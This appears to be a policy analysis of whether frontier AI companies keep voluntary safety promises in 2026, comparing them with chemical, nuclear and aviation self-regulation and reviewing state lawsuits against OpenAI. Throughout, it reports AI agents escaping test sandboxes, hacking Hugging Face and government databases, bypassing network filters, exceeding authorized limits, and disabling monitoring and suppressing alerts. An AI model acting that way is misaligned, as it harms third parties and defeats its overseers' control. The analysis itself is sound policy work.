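*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a group of approved partners without submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that similar American organizations did get access. The institute had recently published findings on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Mythos 5, so the public lost a check that had found problems before.

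Anthropic gave no direct explanation and declined to comment, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language news report *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. The week before, it had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. In June the US government had temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Some British officials suspect it also asked Anthropic to leave the institute out, but nobody has confirmed this. OpenAI let the institute test Astra before its release that same month, so any general American policy didn't apply to every company. According to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had declined a second time by September 25, and OpenAI was reportedly going to withhold a model too.

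None of this clearly broke a written promise. The White House signatories had agreed only to work toward sharing information with governments, and the words "if at all" in the Seoul text let a company choose not to involve outsiders. Pre-release testing in Britain had become a habit that people could easily mistake for a commitment. If the officials' suspicion is right, however, the test was missed because one government stopped another from checking, not because a company grew careless when no state was watching.

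### Pauses in 2026

The same two companies also held back work in 2026, somewhat to their own disadvantage, so on this evidence a purely cynical view of them is wrong. The table lists the main cases.

| Step | What preceded it | Written commitment that required it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses internal Astra work that doesn't meet stronger controls (August) | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity | Probably the Preparedness Framework |
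| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (August) | The Hugging Face attack | None clear |
| Anthropic pauses some higher-risk training for several weeks (August) | Break-ins by its models during tests | None clear |
| OpenAI pauses most work with tools on its most capable models (September) | Further misbehavior by its agents | None clear |
| OpenAI shelves the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in internal safety tests | Possibly the Preparedness Framework |
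| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model (November) | No incident, according to Anthropic | None |

The first case comes closest to a company keeping a promise because it had made one. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on August 7 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra and paused work that didn't meet its new controls. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, but the company could have waited for proof that the model had reached it. However, less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and it might have tightened its controls even without a framework.

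The other summer pauses look like responses to accidents. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts) on models it was preparing for deployment. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic described its own pause at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

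It is unclear which incident led OpenAI to pause training of its top models in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the pause to an agent that bypassed a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

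OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may have required it to hold the model back. A company with no framework might have done the same, though, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Customers would notice the fault within days and might sue, but they would be much less likely to notice that a company hadn't tested whether its model helps with biological weapons.

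Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain as self-defense. Amodei announced that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he said no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and said that it had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the delay, and Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause nine months earlier.

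Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. This is evidence against the worry that shareholders will always prefer speed, but it is weak evidence, because it covers one day's trading less than two weeks after the company's stock-market debut. A delay that raises the share price is also weaker evidence that a company is willing to make sacrifices. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic's choices closely, thinks that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it loses out in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is constrained by circumstances that outsiders can't easily see.

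Fear of regulation could have influenced the companies in all six cases, but public documents can't settle how much. OpenAI asked California to tighten SB 53 three days after announcing its two-week pause. Amodei proposed a federal law in the same essay where he wrote about the delay. A company that wants to influence a law gains by looking responsible while legislators are deciding, but a sincerely worried company would also pause and ask for rules at the same time. Records of what executives said to one another before each decision might distinguish these motives, but the companies haven't published any.

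The pauses also went further than the companies' stated positions. Earlier in 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Both later paused unilaterally, but only for weeks, which is easier for a leading company than the open-ended stop that the old pause pledges implied.

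### Which promises companies keep

Under the White House commitment on public reporting, the companies promised to publish both what their models can do and how they had tested them for safety. All sixteen reported capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Both parts were scored for the same companies, with the same deadline and the same rule that non-disclosure earns zero, so the most likely explanation for the gap is that reporting capabilities is good advertising, while reporting safety evaluations is expensive and sometimes embarrassing.

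Cost and competition explain much of the rest. The largest developers published frameworks, ran tests and built classifiers, all of which they could do without falling behind their competitors. Stopping work if the risk grew too large, as they had also pledged, could have put them behind, and the four leading American developers weakened those pledges before they were tested. Companies with less of a reputation for safety to protect, such as Mistral, sometimes failed to keep even the easy promise to publish a document.

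Too little is public to say whether companies keep their promises about internal security. Even a published rule doesn't always make it clear whether a company has kept its promise. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the company and its critics disagreed about what OpenAI's own framework required.

The pauses suggest that a leading developer would stop for a few weeks after a publicly known accident. They are weaker evidence that it would stop when only its own staff know that a model has passed a dangerous threshold. OpenAI's caution over Astra is the best counterexample, but it came while the company was already under scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face.

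## What other industries show about self-regulation with and without a regulator

AI companies have been making safety promises for only about three years, and nearly every leading developer has made them, so it is hard to tell what the promises have changed. The table compares frontier AI with four industries that have longer records, on features that affect how well an industry can police itself.

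| Case | Companies involved | Shared reputation | Measurable harm | Expert regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical makers' Responsible Care program, from 1989 | 130 to 160 | Strong | Yes, in emissions reports required by law | Yes, but it didn't enforce the program |
| Self-policing under US environmental law, 1993–2003 | Many industrial sites | Weak | Yes, in violations and toxic releases | Yes, with inspectors |
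| US nuclear operators, from 1979 | 26 in recent years | Very strong | Partly, because minor failures are common enough to count | Yes, with the power to shut a plant |
| Boeing's 737 MAX | One | Mostly Boeing's own | Yes after a crash, much less before | Yes, but short of staff |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | About a dozen | Partial | Few agreed measures | In the EU, with legal powers; elsewhere mostly without them |

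### Chemical companies without penalties

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Most Americans didn't distinguish between one chemical company and another, and they blamed the whole industry. The share with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety, pollution and dealings with neighbors that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, writes that they emerge in industries that citizens and governments distrust.

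Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no pollution targets that members had to meet. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement for ongoing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of sanctions, since it limits how far competitors can punish one another.

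Scholars disagreed about what such a program would achieve. Some expected the regular meetings to shame laggards and spread good techniques, so that members would clean up faster than non-members. Others expected dirty companies to join so they could hide among clean ones, and then to do less once the pressure on them eased. Membership might even help a careless company in court by letting it show that it had followed accepted practice. That possibility counts against Wildeford's argument that voluntary standards give judges something to measure companies against.

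King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which US factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated each facility's normal emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

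The companies that joined were dirtier than others in their branch, and afterward they improved more slowly than non-members. In one of King and Lenox's estimates, the yearly rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after the program began, compared with only about 2 for members. Activists may have turned their attention to non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen emissions fall and might have credited the program.

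The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time to remove lasting differences between companies, and the gap in relative emissions was no longer statistically significant. However, few companies joined or left, so this test had little data to draw on.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the effect of which companies join. Their method relies on companies usually joining as a whole. In an earlier version of the paper, they give the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure from New Jersey on a plant there may persuade Dow to join, but it wouldn't directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's emissions change after Dow joins, membership is the likelier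 cause. This reasoning fails if lessons from one plant help the company clean up another. The published study, which covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the program. That increase is about as large as the average reduction over four years. The earlier version found increases of only 7% to 9% in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some of its tests. The size of any harm therefore depends heavily on the method, but none of these studies found that membership reduced pollution on average.

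Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still avert losses of $180 million a year. A company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion, which can destroy its plant and make the news, while the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on other people. The AI companies' record is similarly better on faults that customers would notice than on risks that fall on the public.

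The trade association has since changed the program. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its representative Terry Yosie answered the criticism by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with third-party verification. In 2005 the association made independent certification compulsory for every participant, which *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* describes as a major structural change. The pollution findings above predate that change, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programs without certification. King concludes more broadly in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs depend on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, along with clear and impartial evaluation. Impartiality is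 hard to secure when members choose and pay their own certifiers, a problem that economists later studied in experiments with factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

AI safety frameworks resemble the early version of Responsible Care. Companies set their own targets and assess their own progress, and no association expels them for falling short. A shared commitment such as the White House Accord can also make a careless company look careful. AI's leading developers, however, are few and well known, so a handful of journalists and watchdog groups can follow all of them, which would have been impossible with 1,500 chemical companies.

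But AI has no counterpart to the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because a federal law made both report the same emissions, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. A law could require AI developers to report a few standard figures, such as how many times per million tasks their agents get around controls. Even if the law set no limits, outsiders could tell much more easily whether voluntary promises were working.

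### Promises made under inspection

Responsible Care's members faced few outside checks on whether they followed its codes. Other companies have promised to police themselves while government inspectors monitored them. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that find and report their own violations and promise to prevent a repeat. The later record of a site that accepts this offer shows whether it kept its promise.

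Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used this policy to study whether industrial sites that promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance. The sites were subject to the Clean Air Act, and the study covered 1993 to 2003. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a history of poor compliance.

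The race model would predict the finding about competitors, because a company loses less ground by complying when its rivals have to comply too. The finding about threats is harder to explain. In the earlier inequality, surveillance raises the chance of exposure and a threat raises the expected fine, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Short and Toffel's results suggest that managers don't treat them as interchangeable. A manager who promises mainly to avoid punishment may do just enough to make the threat go away, while one who volunteered the promise may feel obliged to keep it.

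Another possible explanation is that the threatened companies would have broken their promises anyway, since regulators presumably threaten the companies they trust least. Records of inspections and violations can't fully rule this out, because they don't show what managers intended.

Every site in the study was already subject to penalties under the Clean Air Act, so the study doesn't support abolishing fines, whichever explanation is right. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, quotes another scholar, Salzman, who says there is plenty of evidence that heavy penalties improve compliance. The threats in the study came on top of ordinary enforcement, which AI companies have only begun to face.

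In a companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that sites that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then scrutinized these sites less. But they found strong evidence of improvement only among sites with clean records. A regulator that reduces scrutiny whenever a company makes a promise will therefore do so in some cases where nothing has improved, and it will remove the surveillance that makes companies more likely to keep their promises.

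OpenAI asked California for this kind of relief in its August 2025 letter to the governor. The Environmental Protection Agency could use years of inspection reports to tell good sites from bad ones. AI regulators have almost no comparable records, and they would most need to doubt the promises of the companies with the weakest safety records.

On this evidence, the EU's power to examine a model may do more to make companies keep their promises than its large fines. California has a fine but no regular inspections. Private groups can supply some of the missing surveillance, and Short told Ruvinsky that activists "can provide another set of eyeballs". The Midas Project did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, but unlike an environmental inspector, who can enter a plant, it could see only what OpenAI had published.

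### The nuclear industry's private inspectors

The best case for private standards comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of that year American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the standard account of how INPO transformed safety at American plants. The title refers to the operators' belief that a second serious accident at any plant could turn the public against every utility, including the best run.

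INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other utilities. They spend days at a plant watching people work, compare what they see with industry standards, and give the plant a confidential grade. INPO then discusses the grades at a meeting of the utilities' chief executives, where those with badly run plants have to face their peers. Inspectors who run reactors themselves are hard to fool. Managers may also speak more frankly to them because INPO doesn't publish its findings, but this means the public can't check the results.

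By the industry's own figures, a typical American reactor ran at about 63% of its potential in 1980 and more than 90% by the 2010s, while the usual number of unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year to zero. It is uncertain how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every nuclear utility joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note with self-regulation in concentrated industries generally. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island and placed its own inspectors at the plants.

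Devanney, a pro-nuclear blogger who thinks INPO's inspectors are far better than the NRC's, gives insurance most of the credit. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must contribute if the damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance. This shared liability is a powerful incentive today, when each owner could owe more than $150 million per reactor and a company with ten reactors could lose over $1.5 billion because of an accident at another company's plant. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured.

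In 1979, though, the limit was only $5 million per reactor, so shared liability is unlikely to be the main reason the utilities founded INPO. They had more to fear from public pressure to close the plants and the government's power to do so. The insurance arrangement also isn't evidence that self-regulation works without the state, because Congress made the operators pay for one another's accidents.

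The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) might not have worked without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO had no legal authority over the utilities, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), and the industry didn't set it up to replace the NRC. Expert advice and embarrassment in front of peers may have been enough for a utility that was willing to improve, but probably not for a stubborn one.

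At Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, INPO warned the owner's executives for years about poor management, but they did not make the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then harshly criticized the owner's recovery plan, and the owner's top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked there only after the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice chosen to reveal its assessments to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

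Most of the utilities also had a local monopoly, and state commissions let them recover reasonable costs from their customers, so one utility lost nothing by teaching another how to run a reactor. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, sell to the same customers, and an engineer from one who inspected the other's training runs would see some of its most valuable secrets. Former employees or a neutral body could inspect instead, but their knowledge would be less recent or would have to come from the companies.

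Like the nuclear industry, AI has a small number of companies and, to a lesser degree, a common reputation. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, politicians responded with proposals for the whole industry. But an AI developer that advertises itself as safer may gain customers from a rival's scandal, which no nuclear operator could expect after a meltdown. Nuclear inspectors could also count warning signs, such as unplanned shutdowns, long before a meltdown. Break-ins by AI agents during tests might serve as similar warnings if companies reported them consistently, but they would be much weaker evidence of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

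Legislators could copy this arrangement by making the leading AI developers liable for part of the damage from one another's accidents. Each developer would then have a financial reason to find out how its rivals test their models, and to object when the tests were poor. The developers could run the inspections themselves, as the utilities do, but they would need a law to create the liability, probably an exemption from antitrust rules, and a regulator that could stop a company that ignored its peers.

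### What the 737 MAX certificate was worth

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the expertise and the power to keep a dangerous plane on the ground, but it certified Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who check parts of a design on the agency's behalf. Under rules adopted in 2005, the manufacturer could choose and manage these employees. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing it had a little over 40. The agency's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 plans for certifying Boeing's 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated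 79 of 91.

The flaw was in MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. In the version Boeing first described to the FAA, MCAS acted only at high speed and moved the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let it act on a single sensor's reading. Boeing didn't give the FAA any certification documents that detailed the change.

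*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House transportation committee's final report, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf knew about this and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing also had a strong commercial motive to present the MAX as barely different from earlier 737s, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

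In October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, to push down the nose of a Lion Air jet repeatedly until it crashed. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the flaw could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019. Until then airlines, pilots and foreign regulators had relied on the FAA's certificate, which most countries accepted after limited checks. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later, after most of the world's other regulators.

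Delegation wasn't the only cause. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a company can deceive a regulator that does all its own checking. American airlines had gone from 2009 to 2018 without a passenger dying in a crash while the FAA delegated much of its work. But delegation made it easier for the FAA's engineers to miss how the revised software worked, and an international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the agency would probably have demanded a closer review if its engineers had fully understood it.

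AI companies likewise know far more about their products than any public body does, and they pay the people who do most of the testing. They also keep changing a model after outsiders have examined it, as Boeing changed MCAS. In other ways, AI regulators are in a worse position than aviation regulators were. The FAA had decades of experience and agreed tests for most parts of a plane, and investigators could use flight recorders to find out why a plane crashed. Governments today have no comparable set of tests for approving an AI model, and they can't withdraw every copy if the developer has published its weights.

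When the Trump administration approved GPT-5.6, customers might reasonably have assumed that officials had checked the model thoroughly, though there was no published standard by which to judge. In December 2020, Congress responded to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and changes to them, and by giving the FAA a say over which of the manufacturers' employees could act on its behalf. An agency that approves AI models would need similar powers over late changes to the models and the people who test them on its behalf. Without those powers, its approval could leave the public worse informed than no approval, because people would stop asking whether anyone had checked.

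## Whether governments have acted against AI companies, and what a breach costs

During 2026 several governments moved against AI developers, mostly under laws that long predate frontier AI. California and Florida sued OpenAI, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated several companies at once, and the EU's AI Office began using its new powers to ask questions. By mid-November none of these actions had led to a reported ruling that a company broke a safety promise. The actions do make it clearer which promises an authority can take to court and how much a company could lose there.

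### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Deception law applies once a company makes a public claim, though it doesn't require the company to make one. To bring a case, an authority needs a public claim, conduct that contradicts it, and the legal power to sue. Suppose a developer writes on its website that it tests every dangerous model on computers with no internet connection, then connects some of those computers to save time. The state can sue because the developer's customers now believe something false, even though no statute required the developer to isolate its tests.

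The FTC, which enforces the federal version, asks whether a claim would probably mislead reasonable customers and whether it would matter to their choices. California's Unfair Competition Law is broader. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and legislators deliberately used "broad, sweeping language", according to *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*. Courts take "fraudulent" to mean likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any particular customer relied on what it said.

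California's courts have applied this law to promises much like those of the AI companies. In the 1990s, Nike answered critics of its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and university presidents, saying that the workers received lawful wages and protection from abuse. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued, claiming that these statements were false. Nike argued that the First Amendment protected them as part of a public debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they were commercial speech, so Nike could be liable if they were misleading. The two sides settled the next year for $1.5 million, paid to a group that monitors factories, and no court decided whether Nike had told the truth. A safety pledge on an AI company's blog is a similar mixture of policy argument and sales pitch. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had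 to show that they lost money or property, which leaves public prosecutors to enforce most promises of this kind.

A specific factual claim is easier to test in court than a vague promise. A court can check "we tested this model for two weeks" against the test records, but it has little to check when the White House Accord says each company "should" have certain controls, because that is an opinion about what would be good. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders argued that Hewlett-Packard's chief executive had made the company's ethics code misleading by breaking it himself. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because it considered such a code "inherently aspirational". Consumer law is more generous to plaintiffs than the securities law applied in that case, but an AI company with a vague framework would probably make the same defense.

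Deception law is also harder to apply to promises about the future than to statements about what a company is already doing. A company that sincerely promised to pause and later changed its mind did not lie when it made the promise. The authority would have to show that the company never intended to honor the promise, or continued to repeat it after deciding not to keep it. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge would make a poor deception case because the company announced the change.

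A company can also lower the risk by promising less. While the lawsuit was pending, Nike stopped publishing its corporate responsibility report, and it didn't resume until 2005. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework but lets them decide how much to promise in it. Customers who want reassurance give developers a reason to promise more. A bank choosing between two chatbots may ask each developer how it contains its agents, and a developer that refuses to answer may lose the contract.

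### What California alleges against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the business it controls, in San Francisco. The filing is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on its allegations, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out.

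The state makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out the deception part of the unfair competition claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured its users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, closed environments strong enough to keep a model from breaking out. He says these statements were misleading because OpenAI deliberately left out or removed the protections of its public models while experimenting, then "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI has said that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. That admission helps the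 state, because a company with the constant oversight OpenAI allegedly advertised should have noticed sooner.

Bonta doesn't say whether OpenAI ignored a warning or missed one. Ignoring it would be worse, but the deception claim may not depend on which happened. If OpenAI told the public that it was watching closely and it wasn't, the statement was misleading whether the cause was recklessness or a badly designed alarm. The difference matters more for Bonta's broader allegation that OpenAI "knowingly" developed its models without adequate safeguards.

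Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its defenses were too weak for the models it was building. This allegation comes closest to a broken safety commitment, but it is also one of the harder ones to prove. Deception law covers a breach of an internal policy only if the company told outsiders that it followed the policy, so the state has to match each policy with a public statement about it. OpenAI may then dispute what the policy meant, as it did with its Preparedness Framework after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

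### More than 80 incidents

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted by CBS News, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK notes that these were self-reported losses of control, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The count might include both an agent that sends a question to an outside chatbot and one that takes over a server, so it means little without a definition of losing control.

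Some of the incidents were clearly serious if they happened as alleged. Bonta says OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to code repositories, public information websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. According to IBTimes UK, the state says the models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face attack. Bonta also says swarms of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

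Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about and of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. His office says OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. That article dates the investigative subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to do so. A judge can settle this by comparing what the subpoenas demanded with what OpenAI handed over, which is much easier than deciding whether a sandbox was secure enough.

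If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, his difficulty is a reason to doubt that prosecutors can be relied on to find breaches. As California's attorney general, he had the power to compel evidence, a well-known incident to ask about and a company based in his own state, but he says he doesn't know the extent of the violations.

Much of the evidence Bonta does have came from OpenAI. The company supplied the figure of more than 80. In early October it also reported that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cites both, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers may conclude that it is safest to investigate and publish less. This drawback of relying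 mainly on deception law for enforcement would be smaller if a statute required every developer to report the same incidents. Reducing penalties for companies that report themselves, as the Environmental Protection Agency does, would also help.

### The nuisance claim and OpenAI's reply

A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that OpenAI's testing is unsafe and exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs its social value. This claim covers the main gap in deception law because it doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so a company can't escape it by deleting promises from its website.

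Nuisance law has worked in California before, though slowly. In 2000 Santa Clara County sued companies that had made lead paint, and other local governments joined. A trial court found that three of the companies had promoted the paint for use in homes knowing it was dangerous, and an appeals court largely agreed but narrowed the remedy. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Lead paint was already in a great many houses, but the known AI break-ins affected particular organizations, so the state has to rely on possible future harm to show a danger to the wider public. Bonta argues that a future loss of control could endanger any product or service that uses a computer or the internet. A judge might find that persuasive, or might find it too broad, since the same could be said of many kinds of security research.

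OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that California seemed to be singling out his company, although all the leading developers had found the same problem. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published, its stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. The complaint about being singled out is a weak defense to deception, because a false statement doesn't become true when competitors have the same problem. It is a stronger defense to the charge that OpenAI tested unreasonably, because industry practice is relevant to what counts as reasonable. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that evaluators such as METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain models through written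 instructions. That supports Pusateri's point that the problem is common, though the *T.J. Hooper* ruling shows that common practice isn't always a defense.

California's finances gave it a reason to leave OpenAI alone. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the national total, with half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The suit is some evidence that a government will take on such a valuable taxpayer, although filing it costs the state much less than winning an order that slows the company down would.

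### Why the suit doesn't rest on SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute but not SB 53, and neither of the two claims relies on SB 53. This is surprising at first, because SB 53 prohibits large developers from breaking their own safety frameworks or misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of similar things.

The most likely explanation is that SB 53 deals with catastrophes and provides for modest fines. Pho had reported in September that the attack fell outside the law's reporting duty. To use the framework provision, Bonta would have had to show that OpenAI broke a specific rule in its published framework. The Unfair Competition Law lets him rely on any misleading statement OpenAI made about safety, wherever it appeared, and lets a judge order the company to change its conduct. The "unlawful" part of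 that law also allows a prosecutor to base a claim on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still matter to the case indirectly.

In that case, the state could have brought its first major lawsuit over frontier AI safety without SB 53. People who think existing law is enough can fairly cite this in their favor. But the suit followed an attack that the victim made public. If OpenAI had instead quietly skipped a test, SB 53's reports and whistleblower protections would have been among the few ways for Bonta to find out.

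California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, restore money or property that the company acquired through unfair competition, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The changes would include monitoring systems for the models and secure testing environments, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct may be hard to measure, since it doesn't sell experiments. The state might argue that the savings on security count, or that the experiments produced models that OpenAI sold later, but someone would have to estimate either amount.

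### Florida and the other states

Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed ten counts against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, including deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Uthmeier wants up to $10,000 per violation. He also seeks to hold Altman personally liable, which could matter more than the fine because Altman would remain liable even if he left the company.

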